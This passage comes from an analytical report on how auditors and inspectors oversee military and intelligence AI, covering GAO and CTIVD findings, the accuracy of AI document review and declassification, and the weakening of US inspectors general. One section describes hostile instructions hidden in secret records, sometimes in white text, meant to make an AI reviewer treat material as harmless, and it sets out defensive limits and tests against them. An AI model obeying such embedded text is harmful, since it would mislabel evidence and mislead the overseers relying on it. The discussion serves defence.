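| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four said the project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it and three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some and four had not |
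| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

In defence procurement, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. NPR words the first result slightly differently, saying that requirements in four projects were not "aligned" with the tenets. That could mean the requirements conflicted with the tenets or left them out. Omission seems more likely, since some of the projects were at an early stage. It would still be a problem, because a contractor could meet every requirement without giving anyone a way to monitor the tool.

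The four teams had not necessarily broken any rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from "a memo" rather than a formal instruction, although the department had signalled that teams should follow them.

The unfavourable answers are probably more reliable than the favourable ones, because officials have little reason to pretend to auditors that they don't know whether anyone will monitor a tool. The seven who expected monitoring may have been describing a plan, and a survey cannot show whether the monitoring would catch a mistake. The answers about risk are also easy to misread. Six teams had looked for risks and found some, which is normal for a new weapon or targeting tool. The other four may have safe projects, or they may not have looked thoroughly.

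Ten projects are also very few. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO did not present the ten as a representative sample and warned against generalising from them. Even if it had picked them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The department's inventory is hard to reconcile with the 100,000 agents that staff had built on GenAI.mil by April. It must either count much broader things than individual tools or miss most of them.

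The survey was also out of date by the time Congress could read it. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, and GAO published 14 months later. By then, the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, used Maven in the campaign against Iran and adopted Hegseth's speed-first strategy. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers describe the department before those changes. The meaning of "responsible AI" has also shifted, and the January strategy, as GAO summarises it, now defines it as using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications.

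Two comments from respondents may be more useful to an overseer than the counts. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Together, these comments are insiders' descriptions of Deeks's double black box. They also weaken the case for relying on agencies' own controls, because some of those controls were missing on the classified systems that outsiders find hardest to inspect.

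GAO learned more about how the department manages AI from ordinary records and interviews. The council that coordinates responsible AI work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in that period that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while building its own oversight structure. The council still had no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

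The Responsible AI Division, which runs the programme, had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. Reviewers could establish these facts without understanding machine learning, and an agency would find them hard to dispute. A committee could ask at its next hearing why seven posts were empty and who was doing the work.

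The Pentagon's inspector general had earlier planned for its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) to cover both how the office wrote strategy and policy and how it acquired and developed AI products. The evaluators found the policy so far behind that they dropped the products and said they would consider them in a future evaluation. Examining the products would have brought them closest to an actual system.

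Reviewers read policies, drafts and correspondence and interviewed officials from four offices. A directive setting out the AI office's powers had been due on 1 June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. The department had created the office by merging four organisations, and more than 60 official documents still belonged to those organisations. The new drafts incorporated or cancelled only six of them. The AI office and the department's chief information officer disagreed about who was responsible for the "digital infrastructure" that AI runs on.

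An overseer needs to know which official is accountable for a faulty tool. One Pentagon official told the evaluators that the directive would settle such questions for Congress and GAO. The evaluators put more weight on adoption and warned that the department might not be "achieving the full benefits of AI". The intelligence agencies' audits had a similar slant, looking for barriers to faster adoption.

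Auditors rely on documents and interviews even where secrecy is less of a barrier. In a separate review, GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. Much of the work at the last two is unclassified. GAO again examined policies and interviewed senior officials. It advised all four agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases systematically so that others could use them, and all four agreed. If auditors work mainly from policies even at the Department of Veterans Affairs, giving them access to more secret files would not by itself lead them to test software.

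### Looking inside the services

The Dutch CTIVD can search the intelligence services' systems itself, so its work better shows what outsiders can find when they don't depend on officials' answers. Three of its reports are relevant to AI.

CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (report 74, 2022) examined how the two Dutch services selected and used software that automatically gathers open-source intelligence, meaning information from public or commercially available sources. The committee also checked whether their use of these tools followed legal rules on careful data processing and data reliability. It found that the services did not understand the tools well enough. That is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because an analyst who doesn't know where a tool gets its data cannot tell whether two matching results are independent.

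The committee's 2026 study of bulk datasets found weak control over who could see the data. NL Times' *Dutch intelligence agencies accused of privacy breaches in large-scale data processing* (2026) reports that more and more departments were working with these datasets, with no central oversight of compliance. The study made thirteen recommendations. Bits of Freedom points out that the study was not the first on the subject.

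This study matters for AI, although it did not test any, because the services had used some of the data to develop AI. AI also makes bulk data more useful to the services and more intrusive for the people in it. The findings are much more specific than GAO's. A manager answering a survey may believe that only authorised staff can open a dataset, but access records can show otherwise.

In September 2026 the committee published report 86, on AI and automated data analysis in both services. CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026) ("AI use is growing while control lags behind") summarises the results. The services increasingly use AI to organise, filter and analyse the data they collect. They are developing and using it faster than they are putting safeguards in place or teaching staff how it works. They also lack central direction and a central overview of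 the AI systems they develop and manage.

The committee had raised some of this in 2020, when it warned that the services needed to pay attention to turning law and policy into daily practice. After its work in 2025 and 2026, it concluded that they still had not paid enough attention to doing so.

Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, an article on a Dutch opinion site, quotes the broadcaster NOS as reporting that the missing overview also makes it hard for the committee to judge whether the services are following the rules. Even inspectors with the right to open every system need to know which ones contain AI. The FBI's unlogged filter caused the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

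Report 86 was an exploratory study, so its main conclusions reasonably concern safeguards and management and do not include an error rate for any tool. The committee has shown that the services lack a reliable list of their AI systems, which anyone would need to choose a fair sample to test.

### What agencies did with the findings

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. NPR confirmed with GAO that neither change had happened by 22 October, but the report had been out for only eight days. It is more worrying that officials told GAO during the audit that the AI office was unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while it was restructuring. The department therefore agreed to address staffing needs that its own officials did not expect to meet soon, at least by hiring.

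Earlier recommendations are a better guide to what usually happens.

| Reviewer | What it asked the Pentagon for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2022 | A more complete AI strategy | Closed after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023 |
| DoD Inspector General, 2024 | A plan for carrying out that strategy | Closed when the AI office supplied finished guidance |
| DoD Inspector General, 2024 | A directive on the AI office's role and an instruction on AI policy | Open in November 2024; GAO's 2026 report cites the directive |
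| GAO, in an earlier review | A timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce | Partly accepted; no update from the department by September 2025 |

The Pentagon has been more willing to supply documents than to fix its workforce problems. In August 2024 it promised to label the jobs in its emerging AI workforce by September 2026, but said it would need more money to carry out the recommendation in full. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO still listed its earlier recommendations on the AI workforce as open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on them. The council will probably get its charter before the division fills its seven vacant posts, though a handful of recommendations is too few to prove a pattern.

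An auditor who closes a recommendation after receiving a document is also left unsure whether anything else has changed. The AI office told the inspector general that it had sent out its guidance in March 2023, about eight months before the strategy it was supposed to carry out. The office probably meant March 2024, but the inspector general's report repeats the 2023 date without comment. The exchange doesn't show whether any project team had read the guidance.

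The Dutch study of bulk data has led to a more concrete response. The services are building an application that ties each person's access to data to the permission that authorises it and to how long that permission lasts. They also plan to extend the logging in their systems. If both work, the next inspector should find fewer people with access they no longer need, and better evidence of any misuse. After report 86, the committee began talks with the services on how, and by when, they will report their progress on AI. The committee has good reason to insist on dates, because the same problems have recurred.

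### Following one decision from software to action

Reviewers can examine an agency's policies, the systems it runs, or individual decisions. Most published findings are about policies. The last row below is a non-AI example, included for comparison.

| Review | What the published findings cover | Individual AI-assisted decisions followed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| GAO on responsible AI | Guidance, staffing and officials' accounts of 10 projects | None |
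| DoD Inspector General on the AI office | Strategy, policy and responsibilities | None |
| CTIVD on automated open-source tools | How the services chose, understood and used the tools | None known |
| CTIVD on bulk datasets | Access to data, its storage and its use | None known |
| CTIVD on AI | Safeguards, management and daily practice | None known |
| Justice Department reviews of FBI searches | Individual searches, as well as rules and systems | Not applicable, because people typed the searches |

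The entries are marked "none known" because the Dutch committee may have done work it could not publish, and American inspectors general may have classified reports that trace a decision. But the public record contains no outside review that traces an AI system's output to what people did with it and then to the result.

The FBI reviews show that outside review of a secret programme is possible if the law sets a test for each decision and the agency logs most decisions. Reviewers of an AI targeting system would need a fuller record, but their task would be similar.

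For now, the accounts that come closest to tracing a decision are in the press. The opinion site Joop links to an Anadolu report that attributes the US strike on the Iranian school to stale intelligence and overreliance on AI. Joop also cites CNN for a case this year in which an AI system made something up and almost set off a war between the United States and China. CNN's report concerned false intelligence about a Chinese ship, and Joop's description of it as almost a war may well be too dramatic.

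Within months, journalists got closer to particular decisions than the published audits did in about two years. But press accounts leave an overseer with a lot to establish, including whether the fault was stale intelligence, overreliance on AI, or both. If planners had an old entry for the school on file and no software processed it, the remedy is to update the files. If software proposed the site and an officer accepted it without looking at newer imagery, the targeting staff also need a better check. The inspector in the warehouse example could tell such cases apart only because the agency had kept the data and the human edits.

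Congress has learned little in public about how many of the targets in Iran were proposed by Maven or how often the software was wrong. In 2026 Congress heard how quickly Maven was spreading and how many targets US forces had struck with its help, though officials gave those figures at a conference. GAO's report adds that Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

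House Democrats could not have found answers to their questions about the school in GAO's survey, because it covered projects, not strikes, and closed before the campaign began. Members may have received some answers in classified briefings. If so, the public cannot judge those answers, and Adam Smith's complaint that Congress could not see enough suggests they were incomplete.

These reviews are also slow. GAO's audit took 25 months, and the inspector general's evaluation and the CTIVD's study of bulk data each took about 22 months from start to publication. That is acceptable for finding an empty post or a missing charter, since such gaps may last for years. It is much less useful for judging a model that the supplier has replaced several times since the review began.

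Tracing individual decisions need not take that long. If GAO returned to its 10 projects and traced 30 recent decisions in each, chosen without the agency's help, it would have 300 decisions to review. At three hours each, they would take 900 hours, or 60% of the 1,500 hours a full-time reviewer works in a year. If the human check failed in one decision out of ten, GAO would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure among a project's 30 decisions. It would almost certainly miss a failure that occurred once in 1,000 decisions.

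This would be a modest addition to a two-year audit. It needs no new scientific method, but it does need cleared staff, access to the files and records good enough to reconstruct what happened. Three of GAO's respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, so some projects may have no such records. If an auditor asked for 30 complete files and received only four, the audit could still recommend better record-keeping.

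## Whether software can reliably help review secret records

Software can search every file for faults too rare to turn up in an auditor's sample, but whether overseers can trust it depends on the task. It has proved most reliable at finding relevant records and fairly reliable at checking them against a clear rule, but it is largely untested at judging whether a decision was reasonable.

### Finding relevant records

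Lawyers have tested this most. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, and its opponents will object if the search missed too many. Lawyers measure a search with two figures:

recall = relevant records found ÷ all relevant records

precision = relevant records found ÷ all records flagged

If 100 records matter and a tool flags 160, of which 80 matter, its recall is 80% and its precision is 50%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but low recall is worse for an overseer because nobody looks at the records the tool missed. Researchers estimate recall by having an expert pick out the records that matter from a random sample, without seeing the tool's answers, and then counting how many of those records the tool also flagged.

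Software performed well at document review even before language models. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, studied a 2009 research exercise in which two teams using software got better results than people reading the whole collection. One team's software learned from documents people had labelled, while the other team relied on search rules people wrote and refined. A language model can work from written instructions, so it needs neither labelled documents nor search rules.

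In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared a language model with older software that learns from labelled documents, using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, one lawyer spent 18 hours on the language-model review, while a team of 24 people using the older software spent 1,123 hours. An expert then read 1,000 random documents and marked 73 as relevant. The language model had found 88% of these and the human team 64%. Keeling, who co-wrote the study, describes the documents as deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, an article on the website of the company that sells the tool.

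Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair. The human team's 64% counted only documents that the older software had put forward and junior reviewers had then approved. The language model's 88% counted everything it flagged, with no human approval. Comparing like with like gives these recall figures:

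| Who has the final say | Language model | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had put forward about three-quarters of the collection. The first row should worry any oversight body that plans to have junior staff screen the documents a tool flags before an expert sees them. The junior reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which reduced recall far more than the choice of tool did.

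The team's quality check missed the loss. It sampled the documents the team had set aside and reported that the review had caught 100% of the relevant material. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from that wrong decision and the check could not detect it. An overseer should therefore test the whole process, including the people, against a fresh random sample.

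Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, which is about ten years old. It learned from 2,000 documents labelled by the junior reviewers and roughly matched the language model. Another program first converted the documents into numbers, which took less than an hour, and the method then ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in showing that their method works, but a tool that needs little computing power and no outside supplier would suit an overseer's isolated machine.

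Recall was broadly similar in other recent trials. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested the same commercial tool on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter. It had 89% recall and 85% precision, measured against human reviewers' decisions. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) describes a first-stage search, used in a legal search competition, that put 78% to 89% of the relevant past cases in its top 200 to 500 results.

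People also miss many relevant records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how well people and language models chose psychology studies from 1,131 titles and abstracts. A lead researcher, a team of four assistants and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that later proved eligible. The true figures may be lower, because nobody read the full text of 209 records that the screeners had rejected.

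Results also depend on how staff use a model. In the psychology trial, models found fewer eligible studies when the researchers submitted all the records at once instead of in batches. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports that keyword searches written by language models had about 15% lower recall than searches written by people. An aide who asks a chatbot to write the search could therefore exclude relevant files before any tool reads them.

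None of these collections consisted of secret records. The opioid cases were also heavily publicised, which may have helped the language model. It would have no such help with the code names and abbreviations in a classified programme.

### What a tool would add at the imaginary agency

Serious faults are also much rarer than relevant documents in a lawsuit. In the opioid trial, the language model wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents. If it did the same at the imaginary agency, where 1,000 of a million decisions are faulty, it would flag about 173,000 records, and only one in 200 would contain a fault. Tools can be much more selective. In the 2009 exercise, at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one topic, yet 67% to 88% of the flagged emails were relevant.

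Suppose a more selective tool flags 20,000 of the agency's million records and catches 800 of the 1,000 faults. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4%. Even so, six reviewers who read 2,995 randomly chosen flagged records can expect to find about 120 faults, compared with about three if they choose the same number at random from all the records.

The other 200 faults are among the 980,000 records that the tool did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about 14,700 of those records to have a 95% chance of finding even one fault. At three hours per record, that would take 29 people a year. If they found one, they would still know little about how many remain.

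Planting known faults takes much less work, and it tests a tool in much the same way as it tests an agency's staff. Reviewers can copy records onto their own machine, plant a fault in each of 100 of them, and run the tool. If it finds 80, its recall is probably between 71% and 87%. At four hours for each planted fault, the test takes 400 hours, or just over a quarter of one reviewer's working year. Reviewers should repeat it when the tool's supplier updates the model, though they can reuse most of the altered records.

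The result is valid only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Suppose half the agency's faults are obvious, such as a missing approval, and half are subtle, such as a summary that omits the one dissenting source. A tool that catches 95% of the obvious faults and 65% of the subtle ones catches 80% overall. If the auditors planted only obvious faults, they would measure 95% and conclude that the tool had missed about 50 faults instead of 200. They can model the planted faults on past investigations, but those won't include kinds of fault nobody has discovered yet.

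### Checking records against a rule

Ordinary software can apply some rules exactly, such as a deadline for deleting data, if the logs are reliable. AI becomes useful when a rule depends on what a text means.

One such rule lets US agencies withhold internal advice that officials gave before a decision. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested whether language models could apply this rule to 4,502 sentences that people had already labelled, taken from Clinton White House documents. They wanted a model that a government could run on its own equipment, so they chose one small enough to fit on a single graphics card.

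When asked only whether each sentence was exempt, the small model found 46% of the exempt sentences. When given an explanation of the rule, instructions to reason through it in steps and five difficult examples, it found 80%. A commercial model found 81% with the simple question alone. Good instructions can make up for much of a small model's weakness, so an overseer needs to test the instructions as carefully as the model.

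The better instructions reduced the small model's precision from 71% to 54%, so nearly half the sentences it flagged were not exempt. If officials accepted every suggestion, they would withhold those non-exempt sentences too. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warns that the plan might lead the government to withhold even more information.

The State Department has published the most detailed results on classified records. The government automatically declassifies permanent records after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep them secret. The department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about diplomatic cables and in 2023 applied it to cables from 1998. The model processed 121,536 cables in 20 minutes of computing time, according to an article by the official in charge of the reviews, published by the American Historical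 Association (2023).

The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1. Below 0.10 it recommended declassifying the cable, above 0.90 it recommended keeping it secret, and people decided the rest. It was unsure about 39% of cables at first. After reviewers checked some of its answers and the department retrained it, that share fell to 8%. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, report how often reviewers agreed with it:

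| Check | Model recommended declassifying | Model recommended secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9% of 1,587 cables | 86.9% of 1,427 cables |
| Second, after retraining | 99.5% of 2,037 cables | 58.1% of 405 cables |

Stehle and colleagues blame the 58.1% on reviewers who had misread the guidance, and say the problem went away once the department explained the policy again. If so, the model helped expose a human mistake. But this explanation comes from the team that ran the project, and no outside expert decided who was right.

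The agreement rates above 99% are less reassuring than they look. The department eventually declassified 98% of the cables, so a program that declassified everything would have agreed with its decisions 98% of the time. The number of sensitive cables the model let through matters more.

The department accepted the model's answer for about 97,000 cables, most of which nobody read. If reviewers would have disagreed with 0.5% of those answers, as in the second check, the model wrongly cleared about 490 cables. Since the department kept about 2,400 secret, it would have missed roughly one sensitive cable in six. At the first check's rate of 0.1%, it would have missed about one in 25. Both estimates are rough because they rely on very few disagreements, but they show why an overseer should ask for recall, the share of sensitive cables that were caught, instead of overall accuracy.

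Even so, the project cut the reviewers' labour by 80%, according to Stehle and colleagues. Federal News Network puts the development cost at about $400,000. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still checked samples, decided the uncertain cases and watched for new topics the model had not learned.

An overseer would struggle to copy this success directly. Cables have a uniform format, and the department had years of decisions to train the software on. Nobody has a similar collection of AI-assisted targeting decisions that experts have labelled as sound or faulty, and building one would probably cost more than the software.

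Other agencies have published less. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, has been testing AI for declassification on real data, and the CIA demonstrated several tools in July 2025. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes both efforts but gives no accuracy figures. Federal News Network reported that a Pentagon official told the board in 2024 that linking the rules to models that understand context was a "big breakthrough", but ARLIS (2024) told the board that declassification must remain "inherently human-centric" to protect secrets.

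### Judging whether a decision was reasonable

Suppose an inspector asks whether the commander was right to approve the strike on the warehouse. The answer depends on how much doubt was acceptable, what else the commander could have checked and how urgent the strike was. Researchers can test a search tool against an expert's list of relevant documents, but a tool that judges the strike would be harder to test because two competent inspectors might disagree about the answer.

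Experts disagree even about which records are relevant. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman collected, two sets of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that either set had marked relevant. When one archivist judged the same records twice, the answers overlapped by 60% to 81%. A tool's score for judging reasonableness would probably depend even more on whose opinion the testers treated as correct.

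The legal trials give some reason for caution. When Keeling and colleagues asked the tool to sort documents by specific legal issue, its results were more mixed than when it sorted them by relevance, and often depended on the nuances of the issue. Cameron points out that the opioid trial tested only yes-or-no labels. It did not test summaries or chronologies, which lawyers already ask the same software to produce and which an inspector would also want.

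*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) comes closer to testing judgement by using a language model to grade answers to legal questions. The study estimates that letting the model decide which answers need checking could cut the time a lawyer spends on one set from a little under eight hours to about five. That is a useful saving, but many of the questions ask which parts of a contract a lawyer should look at, which the lawyer can settle by reading the contract.

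Caputo expects AI to help overseers query large government records, but calls using it to check the substance of officials' decisions more speculative.

Software for auditing AI systems has also focused on what is easier to measure. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues examined 390 tools and interviewed 35 people who did or supported such audits. Many of the tools helped auditors evaluate a system or manage standards, but only 45 were for discovering harms. The survey ended in 2023, so newer tools may have filled some of the gap.

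For now, it is safer for inspectors to use software to gather evidence about a decision than to judge it. In a review of a strike on a warehouse, for example, software could collect every report on the building, list those that contradict its nomination as a target, and find similar strikes. The inspector can check each of those results, then decide whether the commander acted reasonably.

### When the reviewer and the agency use the same model

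An agency and its overseer may well buy the same model, since only a few companies make the best ones. If the model misreads a dialect when it ranks intercepts for the agency, it will probably misread the same intercepts when it checks the ranking for the overseer, who would then take the repeated mistake as confirmation that the ranking was right.

In the psychology trial, two runs of one model made many of the same mistakes. Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same records and instructions twice. The two runs gave different answers on 94 of 1,131 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Each run missed about 55 of the 316 eligible studies, and about 40 of these were the same in both runs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 10. Some of the shared misses may have had uninformative abstracts that would mislead anyone, but a second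 run still adds much less than a second independent reader would.

Asking a model to check its own work can make the results worse. Larooij and Graus had a second copy of a model criticise the first copy's answer and a third copy settle disagreements. Recall fell from 80% to 46% with the small model, but only from 76% to 73% with the commercial model.

Shared blind spots can also mislead an overseer about how many faults remain. Suppose two tools each find 800 of the agency's 1,000 faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will have about 640 faults in common, and a standard formula recovers the true total:

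800 × 800 ÷ 640 = 1,000

If they share most of their blind spots, they might have 780 in common. The formula then gives about 820, and the overseer would believe almost nothing was missing.

The best protection is a second tool of a different kind. The older method that Cormack and Grossman tested is a good candidate because it learns from the reviewers' labels instead of a supplier's general training. One person spending ten minutes on each record could label 2,000 in less than three months. But 2,000 random decisions from the imaginary agency would contain only about two faults, so the reviewers would also have to supply known examples of faults. A language model from another company needs less preparation, but it requires another licence and another round of testing, and it may have learned some of the same errors from similar training data. Reviewers should still read a small random sample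 themselves.

### False citations, hostile text and persuasive answers

A language model may cite a record that does not exist, misquote a real one, or take a passage from the wrong file. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the last of these mistakes in legal search, where different cases often contain similar wording. The same problem would arise with targeting files written from one template.

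A simple program can look up every cited record and check that it contains the quoted words. This takes seconds and catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether the model interpreted the passage correctly or chose the right file. A person has to read each citation that supports a finding. At ten minutes each, 30 citations would take five hours, which is a short time for a report that accuses someone of breaking the law.

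Secret records can also contain text written to manipulate a model. A foreign intelligence service that expects its messages to be intercepted could add a sentence telling any AI system to treat the conversation as harmless. An official with something to hide could do the same in a memo, perhaps in white letters that human readers would miss. A language model may follow such an instruction because it receives the reviewer's request and the record as one stream of text.

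The overseer can limit the damage from hostile instructions hidden in records by letting the model only read and label files, not delete them, send messages or open other databases. Staff must then carry out any further steps themselves, and the instructions can still cause the model to mislabel a record. Reviewers can plant such instructions in test files to see how often the model follows them. They can also run a keyword search alongside the model, since a keyword search cannot follow instructions, but it will produce more false alarms for someone to read.

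Reviewers are as prone to automation bias as the officers they review. In the opioid trial, researchers showed the expert the model's reasoning on 151 documents that the expert had marked irrelevant. The expert changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. The model may have found real mistakes, but Cameron notes that no second expert checked whether its reasoning was correct or merely convincing. The researchers also never tested whether the model's reasoning could persuade the expert to change a document correctly marked relevant.

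Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors. The junior reviewers in the opioid trial rejected many documents that both the model and the expert considered relevant, which seems to be the opposite error from automation bias. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the tool could make this error more common.

Reviewers can reduce both problems by recording their own verdict before they see the tool's. Their queue should also include some unflagged files, without showing which are which, so that a flag cannot influence their first reading. If one file in five is unflagged, a queue with 3,000 flagged files will include 750 unflagged ones, which would take one reviewer about a year and a half to read. Those files would also count toward the random check that the overseer needs anyway.

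## Whether skill, access or independence is the tightest limit

Outside reviewers have published almost nothing on how often agencies' AI is wrong. They may lack the skill or the access to find out, or they may lack independence, which includes both the will to look and the freedom to publish. Money and legislation should go first to the worst of these shortages.

Oversight would fail differently depending on which limit is tightest. If it is skill, bodies that can already see the records will fail to make sense of them. If it is access, well-staffed bodies will produce vague findings until they can see the records. If it is independence, reviewers with both skill and access will avoid some subjects, or find faults that never appear in a report.

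The share of faults that an overseer brings to light is the product of its access, skill and independence. Suppose an office can reach 80% of the relevant records, recognises 30% of the faults in them, and has a head who lets 90% of its findings through. About 22% of the faults would then come to light. Raising skill by ten percentage points would increase that to 29%, while the same improvement in access or independence would increase it only to 24%. Improving the lowest figure therefore helps most, and which figure is lowest may differ from one body to the next. Nobody has measured these figures for a real overseer.

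### What overseers know about purchased data

The best recent evidence on access comes from *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a survey by the European think tank Interface. It covers personal data, such as phone locations, that intelligence agencies buy from companies. Interface consulted practitioners from oversight bodies in eleven democracies, including the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and the United States. Ten delegations answered a written questionnaire, and Interface followed up on their answers at a workshop in May 2025.

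| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does anyone inform you when an agency signs a new contract? | One delegation said yes |
| Can you delay or block a contract? | None reported a binding power to do so |
| Have you investigated the rules on buying data? | Eight had |
| Can you see logs of how an agency used the data? | Nine could, and one could request copies for approved projects |
| May you audit how agencies share the data? | Seven said yes |
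| Have you done such an audit? | None had |

The answers about contracts support the view that access is the tightest limit, because an overseer who doesn't know about a contract cannot question its terms before the agency signs it.

Some overseers lacked adequate tools or technical capacity, and more access would not have helped. One delegation could obtain the logs but had no tool for analysing them. In another country, the law requires the agencies to supply a tool, but the overseer found the one it received inadequate. Two delegations lacked the technical capacity to evaluate how agencies test the data's accuracy.

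Seven bodies had authority to audit data sharing, but none had used it on purchased data. That may show a lack of will, although two of them had audited data sharing in other contexts. Scarce staff could also explain the gap, as could the law, which may not treat purchased data as a separate category.

The answers are the anonymous views of individual practitioners, and the wording of a question could change the result. On paper, half the countries required prior authorisation for at least some purchases, but approval by an agency manager could count as authorisation. At the workshop, Interface asked about approval by a body outside the executive, and only two countries had it.

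The finding on contracts probably applies to AI, because agencies also buy models from companies, and the contract can determine who keeps the logs and whether the supplier may change the model. But a large contract for a targeting system would be easier to notice than a subscription to location data. Oversight may be even harder if the model runs on the supplier's own servers, since only one delegation described a power to compel companies to help with an audit.

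The finding on logs applies less well to AI-assisted decisions, because a log of who searched a dataset does not record what a model recommended or what an officer changed. Nine out of ten delegations can see search logs, but that is weak evidence of how many could reconstruct a strike on a warehouse.

### What happened to US inspectors general

Recent dismissals in the United States have tested the independence of inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 at once. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from CREW, an ethics group that strongly opposes the removals, counts another ten who were fired or resigned over the following year. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, including the National Security Agency's.

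The law gave the dismissed officials little protection. It requires a president to notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general and to give reasons, and Trump did neither. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), Reyes reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm. If they had been reinstated, the president could have dismissed them again after giving notice.

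Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission, PYMNTS reported. The Court ruled in June 2026 that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Congress would now struggle to protect inspectors general with a law that allows their dismissal only for misconduct. A duty to give notice and reasons restricts the president much less, so it may survive.

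Congress has mostly kept funding the offices, but they have still shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* points out that an administration can reduce staff without Congress by leaving vacancies unfilled. The group's later analysis, *Oversight diminished* (2026), compares staffing in May 2026 with December 2024, and reports issued between October 2025 and March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024.

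| Inspector general's office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

Audit reports fell by 15% on average. The administration's budget plans could reduce output further. The Partnership warned in Government Executive (2026) that a 28% budget cut would lead to fewer audits and investigations and delay the rest.

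These figures do not isolate the effect of lost independence. A government shutdown lasted 43 days, nearly a quarter of the six months in which the Partnership counted reports, and could explain a good part of the fall. Smaller staffs could explain much of the rest. The figures also measure the number of reports, not their quality, and they cover Cabinet departments, so they exclude the inspectors general of the CIA and the NSA.

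Cheryl Mason advised the secretary of veterans affairs before becoming the department's inspector general. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* reports that she struck whole sections from at least one draft report, including findings on how the loss of primary care doctors had affected the department's health system. She also ended the office's early public alerts after the secretary's staff complained about them. The career staff had enough access to gather the evidence and enough skill to write it up, so independence was the limit that mattered. Mason says the office has kept its independence, and she told staff that the deleted material was outside the report's scope.

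Outsiders could compare the drafts with the final report because someone gave the drafts to a reporter. Anyone who gave a reporter a draft about a secret targeting programme could go to prison, so the public might never learn of similar cuts to a report on that programme.

Some of the new inspectors general defend closer relations with the departments they oversee. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general at Housing and Urban Development, told staff that independence was meant to lessen friction with the secretary. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes inspectors general as a whole as caught between the executive's priorities and their own legal independence. Harrison's argument has some merit, because officials may answer a trusted colleague more readily than an adversary.

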